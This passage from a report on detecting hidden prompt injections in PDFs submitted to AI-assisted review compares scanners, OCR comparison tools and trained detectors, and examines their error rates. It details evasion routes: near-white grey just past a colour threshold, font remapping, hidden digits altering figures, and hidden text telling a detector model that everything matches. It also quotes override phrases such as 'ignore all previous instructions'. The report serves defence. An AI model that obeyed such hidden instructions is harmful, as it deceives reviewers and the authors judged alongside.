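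The scanner's main advantage is speed. On academic papers, it took under 0.3 seconds per PDF on average, while drawing the pages with Poppler and reading them with Tesseract took over 20 seconds. At those rates, one machine would need about 50 minutes to scan 10,000 papers, and more than two days to process them with Poppler and Tesseract.

Nobody has a good estimate of the recall of Liu and Ming's scanner. Every rule fired on the test file they had designed it for, which is a minimum requirement. They also tried the scanner on seven samples from a public toolkit for PDF prompt injection, and it flagged five. It missed text in metadata and zero-width characters, which it was not built to find.

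The test for false alarms used 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 papers from security and AI venues. A high-confidence warning means that the flagged construct directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap.

| Type of warning | Web PDFs, any | Web PDFs, high confidence | Papers, any | Papers, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
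| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 0% | 3.08% | 0% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

About 320 papers triggered the font warning. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of them, and all 30 warnings came from the harmless TeX fonts described earlier. With a sample that small, up to about 10% of the warnings could still be attacks. But a conference that rejected papers on this warning alone would reject roughly one honest paper in 15.

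The other high-confidence warnings are much rarer, with two papers flagged for hidden text and one for a semantic override. Liu and Ming assume both collections are harmless, but authors have hidden prompts in AI papers before. They report inspecting only font warnings, so the warnings on these three papers may not be false alarms.

Fixed rules also have edges that an attacker can find. Zhang and colleagues' scanner for CVs treats text as camouflaged if its colour is less than 15 units from the background, measured as a straight-line distance between their red, green and blue values. For grey text on white, where all three values differ by the same amount *d*:

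distance = √(3*d*²) ≈ 1.73*d*

Grey that is eight steps from white (#f7f7f7) has a distance of 13.9, so the rule catches it. Grey that is nine steps away (#f6f6f6) has a distance of 15.6, so the rule misses it, although its contrast with white is only about 1.08 to 1. Overlapping rules are useful here because their scanner also measures how much the brightness varies within the area, which might still catch this text.

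### Filters built into extractors

Some extractors try to remove hidden text. According to its documentation, OpenDataLoader automatically filters transparent text, zero-size text and off-page content. In the configuration that Liu and Ming tested, it removed text of near-zero size, text of zero height and text on switched-off layers. It missed the other eight kinds in their catalogue, including transparent and off-page text. The documentation may describe a different version, but a conference shouldn't accept the claim without testing its own copy.

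Nor can a visibility filter catch an altered /ToUnicode table, and OpenDataLoader returned the false letters from that too.

Kimi K2.6 removed most standalone hidden paragraphs, but usually let the same techniques through when the hidden part was a few characters inside a visible line, such as the "XQ9" after "LARK-27". Liu and Ming conclude that it filters whole chunks of text. A few characters can do plenty of damage, since a hidden zero after the 3 in "3%" would make the conference's model read a 3% dropout rate as 30%.

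### How PhantomLint compares the text with the page

Murray's PhantomLint doesn't need to know how an author hid the text, only that the extracted words are missing from the page. For a PDF, it works in five steps:

1. It removes each page's crop box, enlarges the media box and switches on every layer, so that its extractor, PyMuPDF, also returns text from those places. It then divides the text into blocks.
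2. It searches each block for wording close in meaning to any of ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "recommend accepting this paper". A small language model scores the similarity, so the match doesn't have to be exact.
3. If a block looks suspicious, it finds the smallest region of the page that the block occupies and renders it.
4. It runs OCR on that picture.
5. It lists the words in the extracted block that OCR didn't find, and raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious wording.

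Suppose a block of text contains thanks to two colleagues in black type, followed by a request for acceptance in white. OCR returns only the thanks, so PhantomLint finds the request in the extracted text but not in the OCR output, and raises an alarm. If the request were also black, OCR would return both sentences and there would be no difference. A legitimate searchable scan also passes because its invisible words appear in the scanned image. The region compared has to be small because the hidden words might also be visible elsewhere on the page, particularly in a paper about prompt injection.

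Murray blurs low-contrast areas before OCR because Tesseract can read almost-white words that a person can't, and those words would otherwise count as visible. His Gaussian blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so thin strokes that barely differ from the background merge into it, while ordinary black print stays sharp. The blur could also erase pale text that a person can read, but this would cause a false alarm only if the wording was suspicious too.

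Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. It caught the hidden prompts in all 26 synthetic files (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) and in all 113 real documents that contained them. It raised no alarm on six real documents with visible prompts. On the remaining 3,257 documents, the papers accepted by ICML 2025, it raised three false alarms, a rate of about 0.092%.

Three false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.27%. Two came from OCR failing on letters outside the English alphabet, and the third came from deliberately tiny print. Authors who quote other languages may therefore trigger false alarms more often.

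The phrase list also accounts for much of the low false-alarm rate. Few papers contain anything resembling a request for a positive review, so PhantomLint would rarely have needed to run the OCR comparison. Documents that openly quote injections are a harder test of that comparison, but Murray had only six. Finding no false alarms in six documents is consistent with a true rate as high as 39%.

Murray's perfect detection score also calls for caution, because he found most of the real files by searching for phrases close to those on PhantomLint's list. The ten phrases on the list are all in English and deal with acceptance, hiring and overriding instructions. A hidden request to give more weight to novelty than to experiments doesn't resemble any of them, so PhantomLint would probably never render it, just as it wouldn't render a false dropout rate. PhantomLint can use the LLM-Guard detection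 library instead of the list, but Murray found that less accurate.

Comparing every block would close most of this gap. PhantomLint looks for words in the extracted text that OCR didn't find, and ignores their order, so it would still miss a reading-order split in which every word is present.

The algorithm printed in Murray's paper also stops at the first suspicious block, even if nothing in that block is hidden. The released software presumably keeps checking. But if a developer copied the printed version, an author could quote an injection in visible text on page 1 and hide a real one on page 2 without being detected.

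PhantomLint took 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, so checking 10,000 papers one at a time would take nearly eight days. Dividing the papers among several machines would shorten this.

Zhang and colleagues' second detector makes the comparison without a phrase list. A model that can process images receives the rendered pages and the extracted text, lists any text it can't see on the page, and judges whether someone hid it deliberately. This can find hidden skills and invented experience as well as commands. But the model has to read the hidden text, and Barach (2026) warns in *ResumeShield* that a language model used as a detector can be misled by the instructions it is supposed to catch. Someone could hide a sentence telling the detector that everything matches.

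### A detector trained on matched files

A trained detector can learn which combinations of clues matter, but it can also learn the wrong clues. If software had modified every attacked file in the training set and none of the harmless ones, a detector could score well just by detecting the modification.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian designed CrackedPDFs to make this harder. They generated 4,983 one-page documents from 14 templates, including invoices, memos and course handouts, and made variants of them. The versions of a document could include a clean original, an attacked copy whose visible page still looked harmless, and a "benign confounder", another harmless variant. This gave 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 were attacked. They put all variants of a document in the same set, either training or test, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorizing documents from training.

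Their main detector is a hybrid. It combines features of the PDF with features of the extracted text. On the test set it produced these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 973 attacked files | 971 | 2 |
| 1,946 harmless files | 78 | 1,868 |

Recall was therefore 971/973, or 99.8%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 971/1,049, or 92.6%. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

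F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.960

A set of simple rules scored 0.623, and two models trained only on the PDF's structure scored 0.502 and 0.651. Structure alone wasn't enough to tell an attacked file from its harmless variants.

A model that used only the words in the extracted text, weighting each by how distinctive it was, outperformed the hybrid with perfect scores. The generator had wrapped every hidden message in a fixed marker with an identification number so that the researchers could check that the message was there. The marker and other artificial phrases, which no real attacker would include, were among the words the model relied on most. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the markers from the hybrid's input and don't count the perfect score as a success. A company that tests its detector on attacks it generated itself could easily fail to notice that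 the detector relies on such phrases.

They also randomised the labels and retrained the hybrid, and its F1 fell to 0.500. This check can catch some kinds of error, but it wouldn't have exposed the marker, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the marker and the attacks.

The published figures imply that the hybrid wrongly flagged about 8% of the confounders and at most one of the 973 other harmless files. It made 80 errors on the whole test set. Its accuracy on just the 973 attacked files and their 973 confounders was 95.9%, so 79 or 80 of those errors were in that subset.

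The detector gave the attacked file a higher score than its confounder in every pair. A conference can't make that comparison because it receives only one version of each paper, so it has to judge each score against a fixed cut-off.

Unfamiliar kinds of attack were harder to detect. In one set of tests, Thienpreecha and Subramanian held back a whole family of attacks and then tried the detector on it. With acrostics, where initial letters spell out a message, the hybrid ranked the attacked file above its partner only 42.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance. An acrostic is an odd way to attack an AI reviewer, because the model would have to decode the message before following it, and CrackedPDFs didn't test whether any model would. Still, a conference can't assume that the score of 0.960 will hold for new kinds of attack.

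The paper discloses the other limits of its tests. All the files are synthetic and one page long, none are scans, and the tests include no attackers who adapt to the detector.

### How many alarms are real

Most submissions are honest, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Let *p* be the share of files that are attacked, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

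share of alarms that are real = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a conference received 10,000 files and 1% were attacked, it would have 100 attacked files and 9,900 clean ones. PhantomLint, with its false positive rate of 0.092% and an assumed recall of 90%, would catch about 90 of the attacked files and raise about 9 false alarms. The CrackedPDFs hybrid, with a false positive rate of 4.0% (78 false alarms in 1,946 files), would catch about 100 and raise 397 false alarms. The table repeats the calculation with 0.1% of files attacked.

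| Rates used | Share attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint, 90% recall assumed | 1% | 90 of 100 | 9 | 91% |
| CrackedPDFs hybrid | 1% | 100 of 100 | 397 | 20% |
| PhantomLint, 90% recall assumed | 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 9 | 49% |
| CrackedPDFs hybrid | 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 400 | 2% |

If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 8 hours for the first row and about 41 for the second. A third of the files in the hybrid's test set were attacked. If only 1% were, the same detector's F1 would fall from 0.960 to about 0.33.

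The false positive rates don't show that PhantomLint is a better detector than the hybrid, because nobody has run both on the same real papers. PhantomLint's rate comes from real conference papers that mostly contained nothing suspicious, whereas half of the harmless files used to measure the hybrid's rate were confounders. If 5% of the conference's honest papers resembled those confounders, and the hybrid flagged 8% of those, the result would be about 40 false alarms.

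The assumed recall of 90% is even less certain, because it depends on what counts as an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only about 7% of the CVs with hidden text contained instructions. A detector that caught 90% of the instructions and nothing else would catch about six of every 100 CVs with hidden text. PhantomLint might do slightly better, since its list includes "this candidate is well qualified", but a hidden list of programming languages wouldn't match.

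### What a detector needs

Each of these failures suggests something the conference should check before it relies on a detector. It should:

- Work on the original file. A re-saved PDF or a passage from a search index may no longer contain the evidence.
- Compare the page and the text in both directions. PhantomLint looks only for extracted words that are missing from the page, so it wouldn't notice that an extractor had dropped the limitations section.
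- Cover every page and every block, including those after the first suspicious one.
- Check the string that the deployed extractor gives to the model. PhantomLint uses PyMuPDF, and if the conference's tool uses pypdf, the model may receive words that the detector never had.
- Tolerate legitimate invisible text. Comparison handles the text layer on a scan, but watermarks, which OneOffTech notes also use transparent text, may need an exception.
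- Look for false content as well as commands. Suspicious wording can help decide which alarms to check first, but it shouldn't decide which passages the detector compares.
- Have faced attackers who know how it works and can change their approach.

None of the detectors described here meets all seven requirements. The last is the hardest to meet, partly because an author can run a published detector and keep editing the paper until it passes. Liu and Ming and Murray have both released their code. Their tests, like those of Thienpreecha and Subramanian, used attacks that didn't change in response to the detector.

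Gharami and colleagues summarise a study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 well-known defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks with methods tailored to each. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, even where the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues didn't test PDF detectors, and an attacker who has to keep text invisible has less freedom. Even so, a high score on a fixed set of files is weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who has a copy of it and time to work around it.

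Running OCR only on the papers that a faster scanner flags can save time. The scanner flagged at most about 10% of the academic papers in Liu and Ming's test, so a conference with 10,000 submissions could scan them all in under an hour and run OCR on about 1,000. At 20 seconds each, the OCR would take about six hours instead of 56. But an attack the scanner misses never reaches the OCR comparison. A conference has weeks to review its papers and can rent more machines, so it would do better to compare every page and use the scanner to explain what the comparison finds. A service that has to answer a user within seconds may not have time to do this.

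### Flagging, cleaning and blocking

When a detector flags a file, the conference can have a person review it, remove the hidden text and continue, or reject the file. ResumeShield, Barach's open-source defence for CV screening, supports all three. It gives each CV a risk score between 0 and 1 and labels it suspicious from 0.30 and malicious from 0.70. The strongest finding counts in full and the others count for less, which is meant to stop minor oddities from adding up to a malicious label. But by its formula, seven findings with a weight of 0.3 each would still score about 0.74, enough for that label. An operator should therefore check the findings before acting on the label.

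ResumeShield's cleaning stage keeps only visible text, deletes invisible characters and replaces suspicious phrases with a marker. The marker is useful because it shows people that the software removed something. Cleaning worked less well than detection in Barach's test of 104 synthetic documents. The detector missed 5.6% of the attacks, while 16.7% still changed the outcome after cleaning. So at least one attack in nine set off the detector and still worked after cleaning, which is a good reason to hold a flagged file until someone has looked at it.

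Barach's final stage puts the CV between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside as data. No attacks succeeded with this stage in place, but the "model" was a simulation that looked for commands only outside the markers, so the test guaranteed this result. Real models separate instructions from data less reliably.

He also found that every attack that evaded detection used visible text, and suggests that attackers must choose between hiding their text and getting past the filter. That may hold for the nine techniques he tested, all in web-style documents. But he didn't test font remapping, which hides a false statement without leaving invisible text for a filter to find.

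Cleaning a PDF has other drawbacks. Deleting all invisible text would leave a searchable scan with no machine-readable text. Replacing the text layer with OCR avoids that, but OCR misreads some digits and equations. The conference should keep the original file as evidence of possible misconduct. If it removes hidden text without telling anyone, authors also lose nothing by trying to hide it.

Gharami and colleagues propose a system that blocks a document if the extracted text differs too much from OCR, if a passage looks too much like an instruction, or if small changes to the input make the model's output vary too much. Failing any one check is enough, so three checks that each wrongly flagged 1% of papers could together wrongly reject up to 3%. The first check also runs on every block, which gives a long paper with many equations more chances to fail. They used 20 papers, and even no false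 alarms on 20 papers would be compatible with a false positive rate of 14%.

For a conference, flagging is the safest default. Liu and Ming recommend using their scanner to decide which files need a closer look, not to block them. The committee could withhold the AI tool's verdict on a flagged paper, leave the paper in human review, and show someone the extracted passage beside the page it came from. Blocking is more reasonable at the upload form, where an honest author can export the PDF again in a minute. But a dishonest author whose file is refused immediately learns that the attempt failed and has time to try another.
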